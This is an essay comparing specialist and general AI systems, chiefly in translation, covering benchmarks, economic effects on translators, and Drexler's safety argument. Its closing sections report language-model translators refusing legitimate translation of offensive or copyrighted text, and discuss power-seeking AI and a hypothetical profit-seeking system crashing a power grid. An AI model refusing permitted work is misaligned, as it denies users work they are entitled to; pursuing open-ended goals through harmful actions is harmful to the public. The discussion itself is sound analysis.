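Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 shrank the best systems to about a quarter of their original size and made them up to ten times as fast, with almost no loss of quality. Teams also deleted tens of thousands of vocabulary entries for scripts the task didn't use, and the part of the model that processes images. Neither deletion hurt the translations. So far, this is what Drexler's argument about optimisation predicts.

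Cutting into the language model itself, by contrast, sharply reduced translation quality. The original scored 56.3 for Czech into German on a metric that needs no reference translation. After one team removed half of the units in the model's feed-forward layers, which hold much of its capacity, the score fell to 26.5. Retraining on translations raised it only to 44.3. Two other teams replaced the model's large tables of numbers with simpler approximations and scored between 24 and 32. Gemma's skill at translation evidently isn't confined to a part of the model that engineers can extract, which fits what Michaud and colleagues saw when they pruned much smaller networks.

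Distillation worked better. The Latvian company Tilde had trained a 15-billion-parameter translator from a 30-billion-parameter teacher, then used that translator to train a smaller one with 8 billion parameters. Stored at low precision, the smaller model took up 5.3 gigabytes and scored 58.0, higher than the uncompressed Gemma 3, but it handled only one of the three language pairs.

The simplest entry, a 4-bit version of Gemma 3's successor, Gemma 4 12B, did best overall. It beat the uncompressed Gemma 3 in all three language pairs at less than half its size. Starting from a better base model helped more than elaborate compression of the old one, as the shared-base view would suggest. These scores all come from automatic metrics, which sometimes contradict each other. In Egyptian Arabic, a model with a quarter of its feed-forward units removed scored 9 points above the original on one metric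 and worse than the original on another.

Tencent's figures suggest that when memory is short, it is better to store a translator's knowledge less precisely than to give it less knowledge. At 2 bits per parameter, the 30-billion-parameter Hy-MT3 needs roughly 7.5 gigabytes, about half as much as the 7-billion version at 16 bits. It still scored higher on six of seven tests, and on the knowledge-heavy texts it led by 87.7 to 83.9.

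## Whether other fields behave like translation

In translation, the best specialist systems come close to the strongest general models but don't overtake them. In other fields the gap is often wider, and either kind of system may be ahead. General models overtook specialists at programming contests and medical exam questions, while chess engines and weather models were still ahead of general models when researchers last compared them.

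### Programming contests

In competitive programming, contestants read a problem in prose and write a program that must pass hidden tests within time and memory limits. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares OpenAI's general reasoning model o1 with two successors. The first, o1-ioi, is o1 trained further on programming, with a selection procedure designed for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. The second, o3, is a newer general model trained with much more reinforcement learning and using no procedure designed for contests. The ratings below come from simulated contests on the website Codeforces.

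| System | Kind | Codeforces rating | IOI 2024 score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Generalist | 1673 | Not given |
| o1-ioi, without the selection procedure | Specialist | 1807 | 156 |
| o1-ioi, complete | Specialist | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | Generalist | 2724 | 396 |

A gold medal took about 360 points. o1-ioi could submit 50 programs per problem. To choose them, it split the problem into subtasks and wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask. It grouped programs that gave the same outputs on invented test inputs, then submitted the best-ranked ones. OpenAI let o3 write only about 1,000 programs per problem and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. During training, o3 had learned on its own to check a fast program by writing a slow, simple one and comparing their answers.

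Specialising clearly helped o1, raising its rating by 541 points. The generalist, o3, won because it was a generation newer and had far more training. OpenAI didn't report a contest-tuned version of o3. The comparison therefore resembles Cohere's, in which a 2026 generalist beat a 2025 translation specialist.

General models have since beaten the best human contestants. At the AtCoder World Tour Finals in July 2026, an OpenAI system solved all five problems in the algorithm division and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the runner-up. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), the system was a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a little extra software to use more computation on each problem. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the system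 also won the other division, where contestants look for the best approximate solution to an open-ended problem.

A specialist model did about as well at IOI 2026. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026) describes how NVIDIA trained its general model Nemotron 3 Ultra on another model's worked solutions to contest problems. In an unofficial run under the contestants' time and submission limits, the resulting model scored 535.4 out of 600, compared with 498.27 for the best human.

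Repeated attempts raised that score a great deal. In each of the first four rounds, the model wrote 200 programs per problem, and NVIDIA's software submitted ten that differed from one another. Their scores guided the next round. On the 2025 problems, an earlier version of the specialist scored 304 with one attempt and 502 after five such rounds.

Single attempts give a fairer comparison. On the 2025 problems, further training raised Ultra from 45.5 to 59.4 per cent of the available points. GLM-5.2, the generalist that had written the worked solutions, scored 66.0. A smaller Nemotron model, with about a twentieth of Ultra's active parameters, rose from 21.7 to 48.5 per cent, which is higher than Ultra scored before its further training. In translation too, specialising helps small models most, and a strong generalist is still ahead. Ficek and colleagues used the repeated-attempt procedure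 only with their own models, so the IOI 2026 score doesn't show that their specialist would beat GLM-5.2 if both used it.

### Finance and medicine

In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters, on a mixture of financial and general text. *BloombergGPT* (2023) reports that it did better than other models of similar size. In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) compared its published scores with those of GPT-4, which had no special training in finance, and with those of small models that other researchers had trained for one task each. The last row of the table gives the percentage of correct answers. The other rows give F1, a score out of 100 that falls if a system misses right answers or adds wrong ones.

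| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Small single-task model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether news and posts are positive | 88.1 | 75.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying headlines about commodities | 86.0 | 82.2 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 56.7 | 60.8 | 82.7 |
| Classifying how two named things are related | 46.9 | Not tested | 56.3 |
| Answering a series of questions that need arithmetic | 76.5 | 43.4 | 61.2 |

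GPT-4 beat the broad financial model at everything except finding names. Li and colleagues suggest that this was because GPT-4 was larger. If so, the result is weak evidence on whether training on financial text helps. The small models beat GPT-4 at three of the five tasks. The small model for finding names was a statistical labeller trained on agreements like those in the test. When researchers trained it on general text instead, its score fell from 82.7 to 17.2, so it was as closely fitted to its documents as METEO was to Canadian weather bulletins. All of these models are now old, and the scores can't show which kind would do best today.

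The result in medicine was clearer. Google had built Med-PaLM 2 by fine-tuning its general model PaLM on medical questions, at considerable expense. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) reports that GPT-4, with no medical fine-tuning, beat Med-PaLM 2 by large margins on medical exam questions when using a more elaborate prompting method called Medprompt. GPT-4 did worse with simple prompts, so some adaptation still helped, but it changed only the prompt.

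*From Medprompt to o1* (2024) attributes the change to model size. Early language models were too small to learn much medicine from general text, so training on medical text was crucial. Larger models learned enough without it. Exam questions suit this explanation well because textbooks and articles contain most of the answers, but exam questions are a poor guide to which system would be better with patients.

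### Mathematics, from olympiads to open problems

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, contestants write proofs for six problems worth seven points each. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains that people first translated the problems into a formal language by hand. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and learned from each proof that passed the check. The systems needed up to three days for some problems, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

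Even these specialized systems drew on general models. AlphaProof started from a pretrained language model, and a fine-tuned version of Gemini translated about a million practice problems into formal language for it.

A year later, Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points, working in ordinary language from the official problems and within the students' time limit. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) says that this version had extra training in mathematics and a collection of good solutions to consult, so it was partly a specialist. OpenAI also reached gold level, with what *Aristotle* (2025) calls a general purpose reasoning model. But the Aristotle system, a specialist in formal proof, reached gold level on the same problems, as did ByteDance's Seed-Prover.

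By 2026 the olympiad was too easy to separate the best systems. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports perfect scores for models from Huawei and Xiaohongshu, which only seven of the 666 human contestants matched. An investor, Deedy Das, gave the same problems to general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot and to a system from the start-up Axiom Math, and reported that all four scored 42 out of 42. Specialised systems also remain strong on the Putnam, a contest for university students. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two formal-proof systems, one of them Axiom's, that solved all twelve of the 2025 problems.

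NVIDIA's entry at IMO 2026, described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026), combined a general model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, with two narrower versions trained further on proofs. A second version could solve problems that the first could not, whereas doubling one version's attempts added little. The system scored 30, one point above the gold threshold. The language models it used to judge its proofs had estimated a score of about 32, because they gave too much credit to two proofs that the official graders awarded one point each.

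Generalists have produced the most famous research results. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a general-purpose reasoning model had disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a set can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents solved that problem in 88 hours. They ran on an internal model with unprecedented performance on OpenAI's benchmarks, including mathematics. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis in November with an internal version of Claude. Axiom's specialist has also proved new theorems, including a conjecture about numerical semigroups, but the problems it solved are much less famous.

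General models still use formal proof, and the Lean proof checker, an extremely narrow program, is now one of their tools. GPT-6 Astra spent 17 hours formalizing the Navier–Stokes proof in Lean, and the Riemann proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code.

### Chess

Chess players have ratings on the Elo scale. A player rated R_A who meets one rated R_B should score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

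points per game, with a draw counting as half. Someone rated 400 points below an opponent should therefore score about 0.09.

*LLM CHESS* (2025) found that only one of the general models it tested, OpenAI's o3 on a low setting, played better than the average chess.com user, who is rated 611. Magnus Carlsen is rated 2839 there, and engines such as Stockfish, which search enormous numbers of positions, are far stronger than he is.

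More recent general models play much better. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro was roughly even with a version of Stockfish limited to a rating of 2200 over 20 games. But it chose its moves from a list supplied by Stockfish, so some of its strength came from the engine. *Game Arena* (2026) had general models play one another and used Stockfish to judge the quality of their moves. The models differed mainly in the middle and end of the game. None of these tests covers the general models released in autumn 2026, so the gap may be smaller now.

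A language model can play strong chess when trained on the game. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) estimates a rating of 2630 for a Llama model trained on chess, compared with about 1750 for the general GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites work in which a language model combined with search reached grandmaster level. General models therefore seem to lack chess training and search, which their developers could add. There is little reason to think that knowledge of law or medicine would improve their chess.

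### Protein shapes and the weather

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and AlphaFold predicts that shape from the sequence. General models can do a little of this. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026) tested three of them on predicting which amino acids end up touching, counting only pairs at least 24 places apart in the chain. Between 19 and 37 per cent of their answers were right, against 2 per cent for guessing. The test used only twelve proteins, and the researchers did not run AlphaFold on them. Still, there is little doubt that AlphaFold is better, since it predicts the position of every atom and most of the contacts the general models listed were wrong.

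Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Calpha*, connected the general model Qwen to SimpleFold, a specialist network already trained to predict protein structures. Qwen can answer in words or write a special token that passes its internal representation of the protein to SimpleFold, which produces the structure. The training for this cut Qwen's accuracy on 350 general-knowledge questions from 77.4 to 70.3 per cent, a loss that Goldfeder and colleagues would expect. The team has not yet tested whether Qwen's reasoning in language can improve the predicted structures.

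In weather forecasting, too, a new kind of system has taken the lead, but both it and the system it overtook are narrow. For decades forecasters have solved the equations of the atmosphere on a grid, which takes some of the world's largest computers. *Diffusion Precipitation Generation with Medium-range Weather Forecasting* (2026) says Huawei's Pangu-Weather was the first AI model to forecast more accurately than this method. Its four networks predict the weather 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead, so a 31-hour forecast needs only three steps, of 24, 6 and 1 hours. Together the networks have 256 million parameters, fewer than Google's twelve-pair translator of 2016. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) reports that a later model matched the leading physics-based forecast and in many respects beat it, while running orders of magnitude faster.

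*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey published in August 2026, concludes that no agent built on a language model matches the specialised systems at numerical forecasting. Such agents can help once a forecast has been made, for example by interpreting a warning or working out which authority should respond. The survey adds that researchers shouldn't count this as forecasting skill, because it doesn't change the specialised system's numbers.

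### What decides which kind of system wins

One possible explanation is that specialists keep their lead where the input is a fixed kind of data, such as a chess position or a grid of temperatures, and a computer can calculate or simulate whether the output is good. Under this explanation, generalists win where a task draws on open-ended knowledge that people express in language. The table compares this explanation with the cases.

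| Task | Fixed kind of data? | Can a program check the output? | Ahead when last compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes | Yes | Specialist |
| Protein shapes | Yes | Yes, against measured shapes | Specialist |
| Weather forecasting | Yes | Yes, once the day arrives | Specialist |
| Programming contests | No | Yes | Generalist on one attempt |
| Research mathematics | No | Yes, if the proof is formal | Generalist |
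| Medical exam questions | No | Only with an answer key | Generalist, 2023 |
| Labelling financial text | Partly | Only with an answer key | Mostly small specialists, 2023 |
| Translation | No | No | Generalist, by a little |

The first column of answers matches the results well, but the second doesn't. A program can check contest code and formal proofs, and generalists lead at both. This makes sense because a reliable check helps any system that can use it. The check can supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which is how OpenAI made o3 so much better than o1, and it can pick out the one good answer among hundreds of bad ones.

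At IOI 2026, NVIDIA stored its model's parameters less precisely, which lowered the score on a single attempt from 59.4 to 52.8 per cent but made the model 3.7 times as fast. This was worth doing because the contest's judge would identify the programs that worked. A translation company can't be sure of the same benefit, because metrics often fail to pick the best of several good translations.

Fixed data probably favours specialists because the rest of a general model's knowledge doesn't help there and only makes the model more expensive, as in Drexler's argument about optimisation. The specialists' history fits this account. AlphaFold and Pangu-Weather learned their fields without starting from a general language model, whereas o1-ioi, Med-PaLM 2 and AlphaProof all started from one. When a new generalist overtakes a specialist like Med-PaLM 2, it is beating an adapted version of an earlier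 generalist, so the result is only weak evidence against Barnett's view that developers will keep adapting each new base model.

The labelling tasks fit the explanation least well. Finding names in an agreement is a language task, yet a small statistical program beat GPT-4 at it by 26 points. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Bioinformatics* (2025) describes a similar case, in which GPT-4 did well at extracting protein interactions from the simpler collections of scientific text, but small fine-tuned models were more accurate on the harder ones. These tasks require a system to apply somebody's labelling rules exactly, and thousands of labelled examples may convey such rules better than a prompt does. The explanation could be made to fit by calling the labels a fixed kind of data, but stretching it to cover each exception would soon make it impossible to disprove.

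A rival explanation is that AI systems do best at what their developers train them to do. AI companies have worked hard on code and mathematics and have little reason to make a chatbot play grandmaster chess. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof doesn't extend far beyond such abstract fields. If so, the model is less a generalist than a model trained intensively in several specialities. The chess-trained Llama suggests that effort explains at least part of the gap in chess. A general model that beat Stockfish or the weather models without using them as tools would help decide between the two explanations. If it did so after heavy training on chess or weather data, lack of effort was the obstacle. If its broad training made the difference, the first explanation is wrong.

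Translation is like medicine and programming in that its input can be about anything and no program can compute the right answer. The explanation therefore predicts that generalists will lead, as they have in WMT's recent human grading. Their lead is small because the specialists they compete with are built on general models and already have much of the same knowledge. Specialists can have the advantage where the texts are narrow. METEO's bulletins were close to a fixed kind of data, and a program can check the terms and codes in Tencent's game text.

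## Whether narrow competence is enough for economic purposes

A service can be worth having without matching the best system in its field. Much of what people would like translated never reaches a professional translator, because the fee is more than the translation is worth to them. Suppose an online seller gains 20 cents from a perfect translation of a listing and 15 cents from a clumsy one. A human translator charges $2, a weak program costs a tenth of a cent and an excellent program costs one cent. The seller loses $1.80 by hiring the human, gains 14.9 cents from the weak program and gains 19 cents from the excellent one. The weak program therefore provides most of the available benefit. This would not hold for a drug leaflet, where a clumsy translation could be worse than no translation.

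### What eBay gained from better item titles

The best-known measurement of this kind of benefit comes from the online marketplace eBay. Until 2014, eBay translated item titles with Microsoft's Bing Translator, which handles any kind of text. It then switched to its own system, starting with English and Spanish to help trade between the United States and Latin America. According to MIT News' *When machine learning packs an economic punch*, three experts accepted or rejected sample translations, and the share of acceptable Spanish titles rose from 82 to 90 per cent.

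In *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?*, Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2019) used eBay's sales records to study how the new translation system affected trade. Exports between countries where people could use the system rose by 10.9 per cent. Erik Brynjolfsson told MIT News that making the world 26 per cent smaller would have had the same effect on trade in the goods studied.

A before-and-after comparison alone can't rule out other causes of the increase, such as a change in exchange rates. But the increase was larger for items with longer titles, by 1.06 per cent for each extra word. This is good evidence that the translations caused the growth, because a better translator has more to improve in a long title, while a stronger peso would make American goods cheaper in Mexico regardless of title length. The sales records can't show how much of the growth was new trade and how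 much came from people who would otherwise have bought the same thing in a local shop.

The translator was poor by today's standards. It came two years before Google's neural system, and the experts still rejected one title in ten. The service was narrow and well below professional quality, but an increase of eight percentage points in the share of titles the experts accepted was enough to raise exports by a tenth. Shoppers could also see a photograph and a price, which probably made up for many bad titles.

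*The 2020s Political Economy of Machine Translation* (2020) cites a higher figure from an earlier version of the study, 17 to 21 per cent for American exports to Spanish-speaking Latin America. It also estimates that halving the remaining language barrier between two markets would increase their trade by roughly 16 per cent. Brynjolfsson is more cautious about extending the result, noting that eBay had to change very little else to benefit from the translator. Most uses of AI require a company to redesign its work and retrain its staff first, so productivity may fall before it rises.

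### What translation software did to translators' jobs

The same software competes with professional translators. Llanos-Paredes and Frey, at the University of Oxford, compared 695 local labour markets in the United States over the years after Google released Translate as a phone app in 2010. Translator employment did worse where people used Google Translate more.

The places could have differed in other ways. For example, a city with many new immigrants might use the app more and also need more interpreters. To address this, the researchers used an instrumental variable, which is a factor that affects how much people use the app but should have no other effect on translators' jobs. They also ran placebo tests, in which they checked for an effect where there shouldn't be one. Both methods supported the original finding.

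Frey, in *AI and the Need for Translations and Foreign Language Skills*, estimates that about 28,000 fewer translator jobs appeared between 2010 and 2023 than would have without machine translation. Frey and Llanos-Paredes also examined millions of job advertisements and found that fewer asked for Spanish, Chinese, German, French or Japanese where people used machine translation heavily, though the effect was milder in IT and engineering. So machine translation, a narrow service, also took over a small part of many other jobs, such as speaking Spanish with customers as a sales assistant.

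The study compares regions, so it can't detect a loss that hit every region equally. A translator in Denver can also work for a client in Boston, which makes the connection between local use of the app and local jobs harder to measure. However, nearly all of the period came before ChatGPT, so the study isolates fairly well the effect of translation-only software, which reduced hiring even though it was much worse than a professional translator.

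*Does AI Replace Labor (yet) ?* compares languages instead of regions. It uses records from a large freelancing website and treats the launch of Google's neural translator as a natural experiment. The number of translation jobs on the site fell considerably for the languages the translator covered, and standardised work fell more than creative work. Comparing languages removes influences that affect all freelancers alike, but it can't show whether the clients who stopped posting jobs used Google or took their work to an agency.

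### Jobs and pay in 2026

Michigan Public (2024) reported in June that the "great AI massacre" of translators' jobs had not arrived. But two years later, the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reported that translators and interpreters' share of American employment was almost 20 per cent below its peak, and that their typical pay was consistently below the average for the whole economy for the first time. These figures cover only employees. On large freelance websites, the number of new translation projects fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's launch.

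Numbers like these can't separate the effect of AI from everything else that happened at the same time, which the regional study tried to do, or the effect of specialised translators from that of chatbots, since clients had both. But the decline fits what Frey expected. CNN Portugal's *A Inteligência Artificial está a tirar-me o emprego* (2026) reports that he told CNN the 28,000 missing jobs did not amount to mass displacement, but that he thought mass displacement was very likely to come. It also describes an Irish-language translator for the European Union who lost about 70 per cent of his income. HK01's *翻譯員遭AI搶飯碗收入暴跌70% 業者揭潤飾文稿真相* reports that the number of translators and interpreters at the International Monetary Fund fell from 200 to 50, which its head, Kristalina Georgieva, attributes to technology.

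China's figures are less bleak. Fan (樊, 2026), in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？*, takes them from a talk by Peng Tianyang, the head of a translation school in Beijing, who drew on a 2026 report about the country's translation industry. The industry's output shrank in 2025, but the total leaves out technology firms that sell AI translation, so the real market may have grown. About 6.87 million people work in translation in China, and their number is still growing by 0.9 per cent a year. Companies deliver nearly 30 per cent of translation tasks with no human involvement and about 40 per cent through post-editing, in which a person corrects a machine's draft.

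Post-editing has changed translators' pay as well as their work. A Czech subtitler told the Financial Times that one agency cut its offer from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it introduced post-editing. A translator of legal and financial texts reported cuts of about half. In Huxiu's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), four Chinese translators describe rates falling from 350–500 yuan per thousand characters at the top of the market to 150–200 or less. They also say that beginners can no longer get the cheap, simple jobs that used to give them experience.

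Surveys suggest the change is common, though they count only those who choose to answer. For *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, Bowker and Rodrigues (2026) invited about 2,750 members of Quebec's professional association, and 175 completed the questionnaire. Most of those who answered the question said their work was shifting towards post-editing. Asked whether AI was making them think of leaving the profession, 29.4 per cent said yes and 52.8 per cent said no. People who had already left weren't on the mailing list, so the survey may understate the damage.

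### The tasks a translation service leaves behind

Many translators still have work, and one explanation is that their job includes more than translating. A translator also finds out what a text is for, asks the client about ambiguous clauses and takes responsibility for the result. A service that only translates text does none of this, however good its translations are.

If a service covers a share p of the working time and makes that part k times as fast, the job takes

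(1 − p) + p/k

of the time it took before. Suppose that translating takes up 70 per cent of a job and a service speeds it up tenfold. The translating now takes 7 per cent of the original time, the other tasks still take 30 per cent, and the total falls only to 37 per cent. The table varies the assumptions.

| What the service does | Time the job now takes |
|---|---|
| Speeds up 70% of the job tenfold | 37% |
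| Speeds up 70% of the job a hundredfold | 30.7% |
| Speeds up 90% of the job tenfold | 19% |
| Speeds up 70% tenfold, but checking its output adds 15% | 52% |

Making the service ten times faster again saves little compared with extending it to more of the job. This favours systems that can do several of a translator's tasks, and is probably the best economic argument for generality. It also means a small gap in translation quality between a specialist and a generalist may matter less than how much checking their output needs.

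Checking can take a long time. Mark Rawson, a translator in Taiwan, told the Financial Times that thorough post-editing is two or three times harder than translating, because the editor has to examine the original and the machine's version together. The Czech subtitler's new rate is 30 per cent of the old one. If post-editing took 37 per cent as long as translating, hourly earnings would fall by about a fifth. At 52 per cent, they would fall by more than 40 per cent.

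Workers can still lose their jobs even if the remaining tasks stay human. A translator who needs 37 per cent of the time can do 2.7 times as much work, so clients would have to order 2.7 times as much to keep the same number of people busy. The remaining tasks are also not always the better ones. The Financial Times contrasts experienced programmers, who have handed the typing to AI and spend more time on design and judgement, with translators, who lost the part that took thought and in many cases kept the routine part.

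Clients can also stop paying for a task that machines cannot yet do. According to the Financial Times, more companies are dropping human review because they are satisfied with raw machine translation. The contents of a job can therefore change, although the bundle argument treats them as fixed.

It is harder to do without a person who takes responsibility for a translation where mistakes have serious consequences. In Fan's report, Peng says that no reputable publisher would print an unedited machine translation. In Huxiu's report, the owner of a Chinese medical translation company, who charges up to 8,000 yuan a day for interpreting, says that AI can't replace people at meetings that are confidential or involve a lot of interaction. A Wisconsin bill would let courts use machine translation in civil and criminal cases, but CNN Portugal reported in February 2026 that its opponents had so far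 blocked it.

British linguists describe a similar shift in *The Landscape for Linguists in 2026* (2026), a presentation by their professional body, CIOL. Its list of growing roles includes cultural advice, terminology and risk management. One marketing translator explains that AI's errors are harder to detect, so clients need someone to find them. CIOL concedes that its old message that AI is poor at non-European languages is probably out of date for a growing number of them. The growing roles may suit the people who can get them, but the presentation has no figures on how many there are.

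### Combining services, and the cost of doing so

A defender of specialised services can reply that other services will take over the remaining tasks. In the example above, a second service might handle client questions and instructions, which take up 20 of the remaining 30 per cent. If it is also ten times as fast, the whole job takes 10 + 7 + 2, or 19 per cent of the original time.

That calculation assumes that the services fit together without extra work. If someone has to carry information between them and sort out misunderstandings, and this takes 18 per cent of the original time, the second service saves no time. Errors also accumulate. If five services in a chain each do their part correctly 95 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the chain succeeds only 77 per cent of the time. A single general model can read the client's email and the contract together, so it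 avoids some of these handovers, though it can still make a mistake at any step.

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), by Peter Belcak and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia, argues for combining services in AI agents, which are programs that use language models to carry out multi-step jobs. Most of the steps are repetitive and narrow, such as extracting a date or filling in a form in a fixed format, so a small model trained for one such step would be enough. Developers could add new small models "Lego-like" instead of enlarging a single model. A large model would handle open-ended conversation and difficult reasoning when needed.

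The paper also explains how a company can switch from a large model to small ones. The company records the requests that its agent sends to the large model, removes private information, and groups similar requests. It then chooses a small model for each group and fine-tunes it on perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 examples, sometimes with distillation from the large model.

Belcak and colleagues answer the objection that large models understand language better by saying that agents break problems into steps too simple for this to matter. This answer is reasonable for filling in forms but less so for translation, where a single sentence can depend on the whole document and on facts outside it. Their position paper relies on results that model developers published, including Nvidia's own, and Nvidia sells the hardware on which these models run.

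### When buyers choose the specialist

Suppose that a company pays g per page to translate with a generalist and s with a specialist, and that the specialist's weaker translations cost it q per page in lost value. Setting up and maintaining the specialist costs F a year. For N pages a year, the specialist is the better choice if

N(g − s − q) > F.

If g is 2 cents, s is 0.2 cents, q is 0.3 cents and F is $30,000, the company must translate more than two million pages a year before the specialist saves it money. If its staff already have a chatbot subscription with spare capacity, g is zero because an extra page costs nothing. The specialist can't be cheaper in that case, so it has to be better to be worth using.

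Belcak and colleagues estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion. They accept that other costs could cancel this saving. A company that runs its own model needs people to maintain it, and its computers may stand idle. If a server costs $10 an hour and can translate 10,000 pages in that time, each page costs a tenth of a cent at full capacity, but 5 cents if only 200 pages arrive. The provider of a popular general model can pool requests from many customers to keep its machines busy. Belcak and colleagues do not settle whether the saving from a smaller model outweighs these other costs, but they note that set-up costs are falling.

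Spending in the translation industry has moved towards technology. SlatorPod's *Inside the USD 30 Billion Language Solutions and AI Market* puts the market at $30.85 billion in 2025, 2.7 per cent less than the year before. Traditional language companies' revenue fell by 5.1 per cent, while language technology companies' revenue grew by nearly 20 per cent. So customers are still buying specialised products. But these figures don't measure how much translation people now do in a chatbot they bought for something else.

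Many of the specialised products contain general technology. Slator's *Data-for-Ai as a Growth Opportunity for Language Solutions Integrators* reports that RWS, a large translation company, launched Language Weaver Pro in March 2026 after developing it with Cohere. Customers buy a translation service and leave the choice of model to RWS. In a poll of Slator's readers, 46.9 per cent recommended buying such services, 21.9 per cent building one's own and 31.2 per cent trying both, though many of them presumably sell the services. The ATC, which represents British translation companies, found that almost all of them use AI, but to very different extents (ATC, 2026).

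Buyers and translators also judge these products differently. In a 2025 European survey described by ELIA (2025), most respondents blamed AI and machine translation for lower rates and worse quality. Buyers were more neutral and said the technology helped them meet their organisations' needs. Their views have more influence on what sells, even when translators are right about the quality.

A specialist can lose customers to a generalist's maker without being worse at its task. SlatorPod mentions that OpenAI released live speech translation shortly after DeepL announced a greater focus on voice, and argues that such moves make it hard for language technology companies to find a position they can defend. But relying on one general model is also risky. Machine Translate's *The machine translation newsletter* (2026) reports that sudden government restrictions on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models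 in June led companies to question their supply. A small model on a company's own computers avoids that problem and keeps confidential documents in-house. A specialist model that runs in someone else's data centre may not offer these advantages, and the newsletter notes that DeepL's move to Amazon's cloud raises questions of American jurisdiction over data.

Some companies specialise their models for a whole business instead of a single task. Ten years after introducing its own translator, eBay had trained a family of language models for online commerce. *LiLiuM* (2024) describes tests of these models on translation and on shopping problems, such as picking the correct product listing out of four. A company with many related tasks can spread the cost of training and upkeep across all of them by using one model specialised in its products.

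## Whether narrow competence makes AI safer

Drexler also expected specialised services to be safer than a single general agent, and he favoured them for that reason. Translation was again his main example.

### Why knowledge might be harmless in a bounded task

Much of the fear of very capable AI rests on an argument from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Whatever its goal, a system will usually achieve more by staying switched on, gaining resources and becoming more capable. Systems with very different goals may therefore all seek power, a tendency Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. According to Drexler, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made a similar point around 1990, using the example of a machine built only to play the best possible game of chess. It could serve that goal by turning everything within reach into chess-playing hardware.

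Drexler replies that the argument applies only to goals that reach into the future. Google's neural translator had no goal beyond the sentence in front of it, and more intelligence would not have given it one. Suppose that training credits a system only for what happens before it finishes a translation, at time T. A step that costs c and brings a benefit b at time t then changes the credit by

b − c if t ≤ T, but by −c if t > T.

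Looking up a technical term helps a system complete its current translation, but acquiring a data centre would help only after that translation ends. Training therefore discourages acquiring one, however much the system knows about data centres. Bostrom also argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. People usually quote this as a warning that a highly intelligent machine could have a terrible goal, but Drexler points out that it could equally well have a goal that ends within a second.

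He leaves open how many tasks are as naturally bounded as translation. He also says the same broad knowledge could bring enormous risks if software used it to run a company for unlimited profit.

The argument covers only what training rewards, which isn't always what a network learns. Two networks can translate the training texts equally well and behave differently on a text unlike any of them. Drexler calls a translator a function from text to text, but that doesn't limit it much, since a chatbot's answer, a computer program and an instruction to a bank are also text. A system that can only return text to a reader can't move money by itself, which is a real protection, but its training and prompt still have to ensure that the text it returns is a translation.

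### The risks Drexler listed

One chapter of Drexler's report is titled "The AI-services model brings ample risks". Advanced services could help people build the dangerous general agents that he hoped would be unnecessary, and they could help criminals and hostile governments. They could disrupt jobs, privacy and military security even when nobody meant any harm, and they could please people while harming them, as addictive games do. Services that exchange work with one another could also start to behave like an agent that nobody had designed.

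Most of these risks can arise even when every service keeps to its task. A translation service that only translates will still help a fraudster write to victims in forty languages. The bounded-task argument is about AI systems that pursue their own aims, so it doesn't apply to people who misuse a service that works as intended.

Drexler also describes a system that would be dangerous despite having a one-line goal. Developers give a learning system internet access and reward it for the money that flows into certain accounts. It could profit by betting that a share price will fall and then crashing a power grid. The job sounds narrow, but the goal has no natural end and the system could use anything on the internet to pursue it. A safety rule based on how specialised a product sounds would not cover this system.

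### Where present translators leave their task

Google's 2016 network could translate badly, but it could only translate. Translators built on general language models can respond to a text in other ways instead of translating it, because the underlying model has also learned to answer questions, give advice and decline requests.

*On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs* (2024) collected cases in which language models refused to translate or added comments of their own. The models refused text they classified as offensive or as copyrighted lyrics, and text that was too short to interpret or contained only a link. Asking for more context may be sensible, and human translators do it too. Refusing to translate offensive text is a more serious failure, since a court may need the exact wording of a threat.

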